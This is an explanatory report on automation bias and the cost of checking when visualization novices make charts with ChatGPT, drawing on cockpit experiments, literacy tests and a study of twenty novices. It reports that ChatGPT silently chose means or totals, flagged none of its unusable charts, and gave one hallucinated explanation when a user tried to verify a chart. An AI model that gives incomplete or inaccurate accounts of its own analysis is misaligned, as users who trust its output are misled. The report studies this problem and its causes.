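# Automation bias and the burden of checking when novices rely on AI-generated charts

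## Automation bias, the cost of checking, and how an AI makes a chart

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the evidence warrants. It leads people to act on the system's errors, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Psychologists studying automated cockpits began researching it in the 1990s, and researchers have since looked for it among radiologists, police officers, senior executives and recruiters.

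AI-generated charts are a newer setting for the problem. A person can upload a spreadsheet to a conversational system such as ChatGPT, describe the chart they want in everyday words, and get back a chart with a few sentences of commentary. This suits visualization novices, people without training or practical experience in making charts or analysing data. But to find a mistake in the chart, they would need much of the same knowledge they would have needed to make it themselves. Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Visualizing*, observed twenty such novices working with ChatGPT, but studies like this are rare. Most of the evidence on how people check a machine's output comes from students in flight simulators, doctors and paid online participants, who were looking at gauges, scans or puzzles, so applying it to charts requires some care.

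### Commission, omission and some neighbouring terms

A person makes a commission error by following a wrong output without checking it against other available information, or even though that information contradicts it. Suppose a café owner uploads a year of sales, and the AI system returns a bar chart with the comment that sales grew every quarter, although the third bar is shorter than the second. An owner who copies the comment into a loan application makes a commission error. A person makes an omission error by doing nothing because the system gave no warning. Suppose the file has no data for November, the chart's axis jumps from October to December, and the comment does not mention the gap. An owner who reports the sum of the bars as the annual total makes an omission error.

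Overreliance is a broader term for accepting wrong AI output, whatever the cause. Automation bias is one cause, but haste or indifference can also lead to it. Complacency means no longer watching the system closely. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not cure it.

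Researchers disagree about how to distinguish complacency from automation bias. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, use the two terms interchangeably. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, instead divide automation bias into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, which they liken to complacency, a person follows the system without consulting readily available contrary evidence, like a café owner who never looked at the third bar. In the strong form, the person knows of the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway, as the owner would after noticing that the bar was short and deciding that the computer must be right.

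Jovchevski and colleagues hold that an error of either form counts as automation bias only if the person had access to contrary evidence. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias if visible instrument readings contradict it, but not if no such readings are available. This condition matters for novices because they may not understand the evidence they are shown. A chat window may display the program that produced the chart, including the line that discards a tenth of the rows. An experienced analyst who ignores that line had access to the evidence, but the line is effectively inaccessible to someone who cannot read code. Novices who accept the chart are still overrelying on the AI, but they do so because they cannot spot the error, and urging them to be more vigilant would not help.

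### The flight-simulator experiment

The classic demonstration of automation bias is *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the set-up more fully. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the gauges and map were always accurate but that the aid was not. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

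Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%) of the same six events. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong instructions, although gauges on the same screen contradicted them. Only one aided student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 46% followed five or six.

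In the NASA report, the aid still improved performance overall, with aided students responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events and unaided students to 83.68. The abstract of the published article states the opposite, that the unaided group performed better, and neither document resolves the difference. The error counts do match, since Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same percentages from the published version. An aid could improve average performance and still mislead people when it fails.

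Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors (a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors and 0.44 for omission errors). Simple overconfidence in the aid does not explain the result very well. The aid announced 94% of events, and the students guessed about 81% on average, so if anything they underrated it.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested some remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid, telling students that they must verify, and giving them a partner all made no difference. Teaching them about the two kinds of error lowered commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

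None of these participants were looking at charts, and the students were beginners at the simulator, but they knew how to check. So did the professional pilots in a related study that Aviation Today describes. Virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, then wrote in a questionnaire that such a message was not enough by itself to diagnose a fire. The cockpit studies are therefore good evidence that automation bias exists, but an imperfect guide to people who have never learned how to check a chart.

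### Expertise and the demands of checking

Later studies also consider differences in people's knowledge. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments from 2015 to 2025, with a total of 19,774 participants. Healthcare was the most common field, accounting for eleven of the experiments. They conclude that professional experience and subject expertise protect people most against automation bias, and that the bias grows as the output becomes harder to verify.

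Expertise only partly protects against automation bias. The review includes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Inexperienced readers were accurate 79.7% of the time when the AI suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the very experienced readers, the two figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Outside help may substitute for expertise. In an experiment by Dikmen and Burns, 40 university students judged loans with AI advice, and those who also received background knowledge about lending relied less on wrong predictions.

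Kupfer and colleagues ran the experiment in the review that is closest to charts. They had 93 people select job candidates using an AI dashboard. Some saw a single matching score for each candidate, while others saw separate scores for education, skills and personality. The single score led people to check less, but their decisions were no worse. Warning participants that the system could err made them check more. Stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect.

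Familiarity with AI has a less straightforward effect than expertise in the subject. In a study by Horowitz and Kahn, 9,000 people classified aircraft. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those with moderate knowledge over-relied on it most, and those who knew most relied on it appropriately. Someone who uses a chatbot every day but has never made a chart could well belong to the middle group, though the study didn't involve making charts.

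Two features of the review limit what we can learn from it about novices. Romeo and Conti searched for studies that mention professionals, so lay users are probably underrepresented. And in three of the 35 studies, expert participants did not show automation bias as such, but accepted advice that matched what they already believed and doubted the rest. That habit has its own dangers, but it gives experts a reason to question a surprising result. A novice who asks for a chart to find out what is in the data may have no prior belief for the chart to contradict.

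### From request to chart

How hard it is to verify an AI-made chart depends on where the error entered. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (Brossier, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026) surveys 48 papers on systems that connect charts with large language models, the text-generating software behind chatbots. It divides the work into data retrieval, data transformation, visual encoding, sense-making (producing and communicating insight) and navigation. Retrieval and navigation mostly drop out when a user uploads a file and wants one static chart, and it is useful to add separate stages for interpreting the request and drawing the chart. The five stages are then: interpreting the request, transforming the data, choosing the visual encoding, drawing the chart and sense-making. If the café owner asks to see how the products are doing, for example, the AI first has to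 interpret that request.

1. **Reading the request.** "Doing" could refer to revenue, profit or growth, and the system has to settle on one. An error at this stage is a chart of revenue when the owner wants to know which products lose money.
2. **Transforming the data.** The system cleans the columns, filters rows and aggregates, which means combining many rows into one number such as a mean, median or total. Suppose that some cake prices in the file carry a currency sign. The program cannot convert them to numbers, turns them into blanks and leaves them out of the sum, and the bar for cakes comes out too short. Undisclosed analysis choices, such as a mean where the user expected a total, enter here as well.
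3. **Choosing the encoding.** An encoding is the rule that turns data into marks, such as value to bar length or product to colour. If the system applies a palette of eight colours to twelve products, four colours appear twice and the reader cannot tell coffee from juice.
4. **Drawing.** Software turns the specification into an image. The edge of the image may cut off the axis label "thousands of euros", so that the reader takes 12,000 for 12.
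5. **Interpreting.** The system writes its commentary. It may attribute a rise in ice cream sales to a summer advertising campaign when the file holds no information about advertising.

Some of these errors are much easier to see than others. Anyone can spot a missing label if they think to look for it, but the missing cake sales leave no trace in the chart, and finding them requires going back to the spreadsheet. The novice is well placed to catch a misread request, since the café owner knows better than any analyst what the question was. But the owner has to realise that revenue and profit would give different charts, and the chart's title has to make clear which of the two it shows.

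The drawing stage also takes two forms. In the first, the language model writes a short program, often in Python, and a plotting library computes the length of every bar from the numbers. The bars will match the numbers the program used, but the program may select or combine the wrong ones. Someone who knows how to program can read the code, correct it and run it again. In the second form, an image model generates a picture of a chart. No plotting step ties each bar's length to its value, so a bar labelled 40 may be taller than one labelled 60. There is also no plotting program to inspect, so the user has to compare the marks with the source data one at a time.

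### When a check is worth making

The verification burden of an AI output is the time, effort and knowledge a user needs to find out whether it is correct. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) use the term in *Plausibility as Failure* to describe what they saw when people rated chatbot answers over three rounds of tasks. As the tasks became denser, the raters relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. The study used text, but charts also have surface cues, such as a tidy axis and a sensible title, which probably have a similar effect.

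Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they stand to gain. They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to work out which of four exits from a maze was the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its proposed path, which ran through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

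In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, highlighting the path did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In mazes of 50 by 50, people accepted wrong exits less often with the highlighted path, presumably because tracing it takes far less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced overreliance more, as did larger payments for correct answers. These results fit the account, but checking a maze requires no expertise. Anyone who follows a wrong path will see it cross a wall, while a person may inspect a flawed chart carefully and see nothing wrong.

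A simple condition can include that possibility. It is an illustration in the spirit of their account, not a formula taken from it. Checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the output contains an error, *d* the chance that the check reveals the error, *L* the loss avoided by finding it, and *c* the cost of the check. Take some invented numbers: *p* = 0.1, *L* = 500 and *c* = 10. For an experienced analyst with *d* = 0.8, the check is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 500 = 40, well above its cost. For a novice with *d* = 0.1 the same check is worth 5, and it costs 10. The break-even point is *d* = 0.2. Below it a novice can skip the check without being biased in any way.

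An analyst may also skip the check, but for a different reason. If the evidence supports *p* = 0.1 but the analyst treats the system as though *p* were 0.01, the check appears to be worth only 4. This is automation bias, because the analyst gives the output more weight than the evidence warrants. An observer who sees two people accept the same wrong chart cannot tell the two cases apart. The students in the flight simulator are easier to classify because their gauges were always accurate and on the same screen. For them, *d* was close to 1 and *c* was small, since checking took only a glance, even allowing for the distraction of the joystick.

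Under this condition, a better tool might help a novice either by lowering the cost of the check or by raising *d*. Lowering the cost from 10 to 4 would make the check worth doing even at *d* = 0.1, but the novice would still miss nine errors out of ten. Raising *d* would help the novice catch more of them. For example, a tool that shows the row count before and after cleaning might raise *d* for the missing cake sales.

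The condition leaves out quite a lot about real behaviour. It assumes that the user has a fair idea of *p* and *d*, that any error found gets repaired, and that nobody "corrects" a chart that was right. It also assumes that the person who checks bears the loss. If the café owner's chart misleads a bank, much of *L* falls on the bank, so the owner has less reason to check than the total loss would justify.

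### Visualization literacy and its tests

For charts, *d* depends partly on visualization literacy, the ability to read, question and construct charts. *The State of the Art in Visualization Literacy* (Varona, Bonilla and colleagues, 2025) surveys 374 papers and sorts the skills into consumption (reading charts), construction, critique and connection (relating a chart to outside knowledge). Most existing tests measure reading.

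The best known of these is the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test, or VLAT. *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (2026) describes it as 53 questions on 12 chart types, from line charts to treemaps, with tasks such as retrieving a value, finding an extreme and spotting a trend. The original validation used 191 online participants. Its charts are well-formed, so the test measures whether someone can read a good chart correctly.

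CALVI, the Critical Thinking Assessment for Literacy in Visualizations, measures how well people handle misleading charts. According to *Adaptive Assessment of Visualization Literacy* (2023), its designers started with 11 "misleaders", ways a chart can lead to conclusions that the data do not support, such as inverted axes and badly chosen colour scales. They applied these to nine chart types to produce 45 trick questions. Each test-taker gets 15 of them mixed with 15 questions on sound charts, because people also see a mix of both in daily life.

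AVEC tests one part of chart construction. Test-takers assign data to position, colour and size to produce a chart that suits one of three purposes. *What Do Visualization Instructors Want Students to Learn?* (2026) lists these purposes as describing distributions, finding trends and correlations, and comparing patterns. *Read, Critique, or Sketch?* (2026) links the skill of assigning data in this way to ordinary work in Excel or the charting program Tableau.

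The skills VLAT tests should help a user notice commentary that contradicts the chart, and those CALVI and AVEC test should help with a poor encoding. But a person could score highly on all three tests and still accept the chart with the missing cake sales, because it is well-formed and easy to read, and the error occurred between the spreadsheet and the chart. Lee and colleagues point out that none of the three directly tests what a person has to do when making charts with AI, such as explaining the goal to the system, judging its analysis choices and asking for revisions.

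## Twenty novices making charts with ChatGPT

Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, asked novices to make charts with ChatGPT and recorded what happened. Their study is the most direct evidence on the subject because it looked at both novices and charts. However, it is small, and it describes what went wrong better than it explains why.

### Participants, tasks and coding

The twenty participants were novices in the strict sense that they had neither training nor practice. Researchers define "novice" differently. Burns, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Who Do We Mean When We Talk About Visualization Novices?*, reviewed 79 visualization papers about novices, non-experts or the general public and found an explicit definition in only 15. The definitions in their survey include a computer user who has never programmed and someone who makes charts for work without training in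 data analysis. An office worker who builds a sales chart in Excel every month could be a novice under both definitions, but would not have qualified for the Davis study, whose results concern people with even less experience.

Lee and colleagues used two small datasets, one on cars (including horsepower, fuel economy and region) and one on films (including budgets, takings and genre). Each participant did three tasks, each in a separate ChatGPT session, for 60 sessions in all. In each task, they had to produce a chart with ChatGPT and write down what they learned from it. In one task, for example, they examined the correlation between horsepower and miles per gallon and whether it differed by region. Participants also answered a survey on five-point scales and gave interviews.

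The researchers then coded every prompt, chart and reply using 64 codes. Some codes describe ChatGPT's output, such as an unusable chart or a badly chosen axis. Others describe the user's prompts, such as whether a prompt names a chart type, asks how to read the chart, or contains an instruction that would make any chart invalid. Three coders, all experienced in visualization design, negotiated until they agreed. This removes individual mistakes but not biases that all three share, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the coders' background steered them towards problems that visualization researchers already recognise.

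### The charts and what people read from them

The 60 sessions produced 178 charts. The coders judged 22 of them unusable and another 20 less usable, so almost one chart in four had a serious problem. Most of the unusable charts had errors in ChatGPT's code or so many overlapping marks that nobody could read them. The less usable ones mainly had unsuitable axes or colours, such as the same colour for two categories. The researchers recorded at least one quality failure in 26 of the 60 sessions.

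The charts also averaged 1.89 design flaws each, according to the November revision of the study. The first version, which Lee and colleagues posted in June 2026, reported 2.47 flaws per chart across 175 charts. The revision added only three charts, which cannot explain a drop of almost a quarter, so most of the drop must come from a change in what counted as a flaw or in how the coders applied the codes. The flaws also differ in how much harm they do. In the June version, the most common were missing units (70 cases), labels that made no sense outside the conversation (68) and truncated axes (50). A missing unit may be only a nuisance when the chart's title mentions miles per gallon, but a truncated axis, which starts at a value other than zero, can make a small difference between two bars look large.

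Other researchers have had trouble counting flaws. *Read, Critique, or Sketch?* asked people to criticise charts aloud and at first scored them against a list of known faults, but dropped the list after a pilot with five online workers. Some people criticised a chart's 3D effect and others defended it, and both could have good reasons. An average of 1.89 flaws therefore measures how far the charts departed from experts' standards, which is only a rough guide to how badly they would mislead someone.

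Participants wrote down 11 factually wrong conclusions, which are closer to actual harm. According to Lee and colleagues, ten came from poor charts, and none was copied from ChatGPT's commentary.

The link between false insights and poor charts is weaker than it sounds. In the June version, "poor" covers any chart with a suboptimal design as well as the unusable and cluttered ones, and every chart had at least one design flaw, so nearly any false insight would have been based on a flawed chart. The absence of copying is more informative, because ChatGPT misinterpreted 33 charts by the June version's count, which gave participants plenty of wrong commentary to copy.

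Much of the commentary was also hard to check. Lee and colleagues sorted it into four levels:

- descriptions of the chart itself, such as which variable is on which axis (117 of the 175 charts in the June version)
- exact facts, such as the highest value (9 charts)
- visible patterns, such as a sharp decrease (53 charts)
- explanations that draw on knowledge from outside the dataset (36 charts)

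A third of the charts came without even a basic description of what they showed. ChatGPT offered hardly any exact facts, which are the easiest statements for a novice to verify. For example, a novice can find the highest point on the chart and compare it with the text. ChatGPT was four times as likely to bring in outside knowledge as to state an exact fact. In one session, it attributed changes in average fuel economy to the oil crisis and emission rules, which may well be right but can't be confirmed from a table of cars.

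### Why people trusted the results

In the survey, participants rated their confidence in the output at 3.73 out of 5 on average and their satisfaction at 3.93. Their intention to verify averaged 2.93, just below the middle of the scale, though Lee and colleagues call it low. With a standard error of 0.28, the true average could be slightly above the midpoint. Participants' behavior is more telling than their stated intentions. Across all 60 sessions, the researchers found only three attempts to verify data, each by a different participant.

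In the interviews, two cues seemed to make people trust ChatGPT. Seven participants judged it by whether it appeared to do what they asked. One of them, who gave it the top trust rating of 5, said it "gives almost exactly what I wanted". Eight mentioned how clear the charts looked. One called the output "very understandable" and rated it highly, although the charts in that person's sessions averaged 2.4 flaws in the June version.

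Both cues are somewhat informative. A system that returns a pie chart when the user asked for a line chart probably deserves less trust, and so does one whose labels overlap. But obedience mainly shows how well the system read the request, and apparent clarity mainly shows how well it drew the chart. Users can't tell from either cue what happened to the data in between. In the cost model, judging a chart by these cues is a check that takes very little effort and has a low chance of revealing an error.

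The participants did not apply the first cue very reliably either. In the June version, ChatGPT failed to follow instructions in 12 sessions, mostly when a prompt contained several requirements. One participant asked how fuel efficiency had changed across models and regions, and received a line chart that showed regions but left out models. A novice could have caught this by rereading the prompt. Following the prompt is also a poor sign of quality if the prompt is faulty. Thirteen participants wrote at least one prompt that was ambiguous or could not produce a valid chart, such as a request for the "top 50 cars" that didn't specify how to rank them. The chart is still arbitrary when ChatGPT visibly follows such a prompt.

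Seven of the twenty participants expressed scepticism about ChatGPT's output at some point, and one told the interviewer, "I don't really trust it when it comes to complicated graphs." Only two of these seven tried to verify data, as did one other participant. Six participants, including two of the sceptics, assumed that ChatGPT was reliable or left the checking to it.

Even the three attempts at checking mainly consisted of asking ChatGPT for its equations or how it had combined the rows, so they were not independent. A truthful answer might reveal a total where the user expected a mean, but the explanation comes from the same system that made the error, and a novice has no separate way to confirm it. Lee and colleagues reproduce one example in which the reply to a user trying to verify a chart contained a hallucination, a statement with no basis in the chart.

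Five participants said they would trust ChatGPT more if it justified its choices. But a justification can raise trust without improving the chart, and the study did not test whether justifications help novices find errors.

### Failed repairs

ChatGPT flagged none of the 42 unusable or less usable charts. It also missed the faulty instruction in 20 of the 22 prompts that contained one. A user who assumed nothing was wrong because ChatGPT reported no problem would have made an omission error.

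The participants made 16 attempts to remove clutter, and 11 failed. They made nine attempts to fix an unusable chart, and eight failed. There were 22 unusable charts, so they did not try to fix at least 13 of them. Some participants may have seen the problem and moved on without mentioning it, so this does not measure how often they noticed.

One participant tried to declutter a chart by asking for two variables on different axes. The instruction made no sense for that kind of chart, but ChatGPT followed it anyway and produced an unusable result. Another participant asked for a small adjustment to make a chart easier to read, and complained that it "completely wrecked the entire chart". ChatGPT regenerates the whole chart with each new prompt, so parts that were fine can change along with the part the user wanted to fix.

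These failures matter for the cost model, which assumed that any error found gets repaired. Let *r* be the chance that a repair succeeds. Checking then pays when

*p* × *d* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Suppose training or a better tool raises a novice's chance of spotting an error to *d* = 0.8, while the other figures stay as before: a chance of error *p* = 0.1, a loss *L* = 500 and a cost *c* = 10. If every repair worked, the check would be worth 40. With the success rate for repairing clutter, 5 out of 16, it is worth 12.5, barely more than its cost. With the rate for unusable charts, 1 in 9, it is worth about 4.4, less than its cost. This somewhat exaggerates the problem, because someone who finds an error can avoid at least part of the loss by throwing the chart away or asking for help. Still, a novice who has learned from a few failed repairs that complaining makes things worse has one more reason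 not to look for errors.

### Delegators and Decision-makers

To examine whether people who take charge of the design get better charts, Lee and colleagues ran a cluster analysis, a statistical procedure that groups similar cases, on the behaviour they had coded in each session. It produced two groups. In the 23 Delegator sessions, the user never specified a chart design or asked a question about ChatGPT's output. In the other 37, the Decision-maker sessions, the user did at least one of these. A request to show how fuel economy differs by region would fit a Delegator session. A request for a scatterplot with horsepower on one axis, fuel economy on the other and a colour for each region would make the session a Decision-maker one.

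The roles describe sessions rather than people, and six participants switched roles between tasks. The June version treated the roles as types of person, which the researchers derived by clustering the survey answers. They then compared the five participants who delegated most with the five who specified most. On average, the strongest delegators rated their own understanding of AI at 2.33 out of 5, and the strongest decision-makers rated theirs at 4.00. The decision-makers were also more concerned about AI and more inclined to verify its output, though they rarely did so. Averages from groups of five are unreliable, and the role switching is a good reason to prefer the later analysis.

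The two roles did not differ detectably in design flaws, averaging 1.33 and 1.59 per chart. Both averages are below the overall average of 1.89, which would be impossible if all three were plain averages over the same charts and flaws. The role averages may be averages of session averages, in which case long sessions with many flawed charts would raise only the overall figure, but the study does not explain the discrepancy.

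The June version suggests why initiative might not help. The five strongest decision-makers wrote 17 ambiguous or faulty prompts in total, while the five strongest delegators wrote two. People who specify a chart's design can avoid some of the mistakes ChatGPT makes when asked only to show a pattern, but they add new ones, and ChatGPT seldom flags them. The delegators, however, often asked for a chart that would make a pattern stand out, with little concern for whether the data supported it. Lee and colleagues found that the two roles were associated with different kinds of failure.

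This comparison has weaknesses. Nobody assigned the roles, so people may have taken more initiative when a task was hard or a first chart came out badly. Session length may also have affected the results, because a single question can turn a Delegator session into a Decision-maker session, and longer conversations offer more chances to ask one. With only 60 sessions from twenty people, the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit of initiative.

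### Do the results amount to automation bias?

The participants clearly overrelied on ChatGPT at times. Whether this was automation bias depends on what contradictory information they had and whether they could use it.

When ChatGPT misdescribed a chart, the novices could check its description against the chart on the same screen, much as students in the flight simulator could check their aid against the gauges. The simulator students often followed the aid anyway, but none of the false insights in the chart study copied ChatGPT's wrong commentary. This is the study's nearest equivalent to the classic experiment, and it gives little sign of automation bias. It is not strong evidence against automation bias either, since ChatGPT's text may have shaped what people saw in a chart without their copying it, and some of its misinterpretations may have concerned details that nobody wanted to write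 about.

Most of the false insights arose from bad charts, where the contrary evidence was harder to use because participants would have had to recognise a poor axis or go back to the data. Some described a chart as visually clear as long as the labels and marks were legible, even if it had a truncated axis or unsuitable colours. They seem to have missed these faults rather than noticed them and deferred to ChatGPT. But Lee and colleagues did not measure participants' visualization literacy, so we cannot tell which of them could have spotted which flaw.

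Results from people reading charts with no AI involved suggest that simple inability to spot faults could explain much of what novices miss. Ge, Cui and Kay (2023) tried out questions for their CALVI test on 497 American adults, recruited online and not selected as novices. These people answered 80% of the questions about sound charts correctly, but only 39% of those about misleading ones. The hardest faults to detect included missing data and overplotting, where marks hide one another. Overplotting is close to the clutter in ChatGPT's charts. In a pilot with 30 people, most of those who fell for a misleading chart justified their answer without recognising the trick.

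One CALVI question resembles the situation with ChatGPT's commentary. It shows a rising line under a title that describes a decrease. Of 141 people, 134 answered according to the line and only five according to the title, and most of those 134 had not noticed the title's claim at first. If people tend to read the marks and skip the words, that would explain why the novices at Davis took false insights from bad charts and not from bad text. It would also mean that they avoided the errors in ChatGPT's text without being especially vigilant.

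Accepting ChatGPT's charts unchecked while saying that it gets things wrong does not by itself show automation bias. Under the cost model, an unbiased novice who did not expect to recognise an error would do the same. The participants who assumed that AI is reliable are stronger candidates for automation bias, but only if they had good reason to think otherwise.

Separating the two explanations takes comparisons that the study did not include. Researchers in other fields have used several:

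- **A first judgment without AI.** *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on pathologists' use of AI, recommends counting the cases in which a person starts with a correct judgment and a wrong suggestion overturns it. Such a person was evidently able to get the answer right.
- **Right and wrong advice for the same people.** In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, as *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts, 12 of the 40 cases carried a deliberately false AI suggestion. The very experienced readers did far worse on these cases, which cannot be due to an inability to read mammograms.
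- **A count of good advice that people reject.** *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the United States Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. People followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other, but in both samples they more often rejected advice that was right.
- **The same advice under a different label.** In a medical experiment by Gaube and colleagues, humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried, which suggests that people may defer to advice in general and not to machines in particular.

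A comparable experiment on charts would be feasible. Novices could first criticise a set of flawed and sound charts with no mention of AI, ideally aloud, since even moderately skilled people tend to score near the top of the multiple-choice tests. They would then see similar charts, half labelled as ChatGPT's work and half as a colleague's. Novices who missed a truncated axis under every condition would have a literacy problem, while those who caught it in the colleague's chart but not in ChatGPT's would be showing automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), which considers how to prove the bias in court, similarly concludes that a single decision will rarely be enough. The Davis study includes many decisions, but all under one condition.

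On the present evidence, the simpler explanation for most of what Lee and colleagues observed is that the novices could not see the errors. Automation bias may also have contributed, but how much is unknown.

### Sample, stakes and newer models

Twenty participants are enough to show that a kind of failure occurs, but too few to estimate how common it is among novices. The 60 sessions do not make up for the small sample, because each person completed three, and what they learned or assumed in the first probably carried over to the next. ChatGPT can also use information from earlier conversations on the same account, and Lee and colleagues cannot rule out that this influenced later sessions.

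Age also limits how widely such results apply. Burns and colleagues examined whom visualization studies recruit as novices and found mostly young people. The average participant was about 30, and in 15 of 49 studies all the participants were students. Of the 25 studies that gave a location, 15 recruited only in the United States. A sample of twenty cannot show how age affects the way people check charts. A 60-year-old shop owner may be warier of a chatbot than a student, or may know the figures well enough to notice when a bar is too short.

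The participants also had nothing to lose. The data on cars and films wasn't theirs, nobody was going to act on the charts, and in the cost model a loss close to zero makes almost any check not worth the time. Research on other tasks suggests that stakes matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. All four studies without automation bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and studies that combined experts with realistic tasks found much weaker effects, if any. Expertise and stakes rise together in that comparison, so it can't show which one makes people check. A novice charting data from their own business would have the stakes without the expertise, a combination that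 neither the survey nor the Davis study covers.

The sessions took place before June 2026, and Lee and colleagues do not name the ChatGPT model used. When they replayed the opening prompts on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the charts had fewer design flaws but other faults. All of these systems now have successors. Anthropic announced its newest models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol the same month, and Google has moved on to Gemini 4.

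The counts of unusable and cluttered charts are therefore the part of the study most likely to be out of date. The findings about people should last longer, since a better model does not make its users better at reading code or questioning an axis. Better models may even make the remaining errors harder to catch. If newer systems follow instructions more closely and draw cleaner charts, their output will look better on both cues the novices relied on, even when the system has dropped rows from the data or averaged the wrong column.

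## Analysis choices the user never sees

Two participants in the Davis study had ChatGPT chart how film budgets and takings changed over the years. Their line charts were almost identical in design but showed opposite trends. ChatGPT had averaged the figures for each year's films for one participant and added them up for the other. Lee and colleagues report that ChatGPT did not disclose this choice to either participant. One participant distrusted ChatGPT's more complicated graphs, but neither tried to verify the data.

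### A mean that falls while the total rises

Suppose, for example, that a dataset has ten films one year, with an average budget of 50 million, and twenty the next, with an average of 40 million.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of films | 10 | 20 | +100% |
| Mean budget | 50 million | 40 million | −20% |
| Total budget | 500 million | 800 million | +60% |

The total is the number of films times the mean, so it grows by a factor of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Even thirteen films in the second year would have raised the total, since 13 × 40 is 520.

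ChatGPT used medians in some sessions, which could give a third answer. If every film in the first year cost 50 million, and the second year had one film at 420 million and nineteen at 20 million, the means and totals would match the table, but the median would fall by 60%.

Neither the falling line nor the rising one would look wrong, and both charts could have the label "Budget (millions)" on the vertical axis. Someone who knows roughly what films cost might see a budget of 800 million on the scale and wonder about it, but a novice charting unfamiliar data would probably miss that clue. Neither calculation is a mistake in itself, and the chart misleads only if its reader takes one for the other. The mean suits a producer who wants to know what a film costs these days, and the total suits a company that rents out studios and wants to know whether the industry is spending more.

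Sometimes the total and the mean are both misleading. In *Surfacing Visualization Mirages*, McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll (2020) chart country data on energy use. The total drops sharply in 2012 because far fewer countries have a figure for that year. The mean jumps because the ones that do are all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and use more energy than the rest. A user who saw both charts would at least notice that they disagree, but would have to look at the underlying rows to learn that neither chart is useful for 2012.

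### What it takes to find an error

McNutt and colleagues call a chart like this a mirage. A quick reading supports some message that a closer look at the chart, the data or the analysis would undermine. They exclude visibly broken charts, because readers suspect those at once. Some mirages are harder to expose than others, so it is useful to sort errors by what a user has to do to find them.

The easiest errors to spot are visible in the chart itself, such as a blank plot or a tangle of overlapping lines. A user needs no data and little training to notice them. *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts* describes a slightly less obvious error. In that 2025 test, the model Llama 3.1 drew the bars for newborn boys and girls on top of each other, so the boys' bar vanished wherever it was shorter.

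Users can catch other errors by comparing a chart's marks with its labels, the commentary or the original request. These errors include a truncated axis, ChatGPT's description of a chart as colour-coded when it was not, and some wrong aggregations. In the newborns example, the prompt asked for births by region in the Caribbean Netherlands, but Llama grouped the data by year and Claude 3.5 produced a single average for the whole territory. A user who reread the request could see that the regions were missing.

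Users usually have to go back to the data to catch errors made before a chart is drawn. McNutt and colleagues give an invented example in which someone entered many of product A's sales under a lower-case "a". A case-sensitive filter leaves those rows out, so B appears to outsell A when A actually sold more. In *Lexara* (2026), a data professional asked for the "Top 10 states by profit" and found that the system had not sorted the states in descending order, so the ten it showed were not the top ten. Bars in a jumbled order might make a user suspicious, but the user would still need the data to find out which states belonged in the chart.

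In *DEEPCHART*, Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often good-looking charts contain such errors. Their 1,482 tasks required models to find figures in long documents, calculate new values from them and draw a chart. On market reports, which averaged 218 pages, Claude 4.5 Opus passed 70% of the checks on the finished chart but scored only 0.28 out of 1 on the calculated values. These scores measure different things, so the size of the gap means little. The data scores are also rough. On the same reports, models on average did better on the calculated values than on the source figures behind them, which suggests that the scoring missed some figures the models had used. A café owner's spreadsheet is also a far easier source than a 218-page report. Still, the results show that a presentable chart is weak evidence of correct numbers.

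In the last kind of error, the chart is wrong only because it doesn't match what the user meant. *Lexara* analysed 80 requests from 16 data professionals and found 27 ambiguous, 19 of them because a word could refer to more than one field or concept. One user asked for "profit" and later realised that in this dataset it could mean revenue minus cost or perhaps net sales. These users were experienced with data, and novices are unlikely to be more precise.

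The two film charts present both of the last two difficulties. A participant could learn which calculation ChatGPT used only by reading the code or recomputing a value from the data, and then had to know what the question was to judge whether that calculation was the right one.

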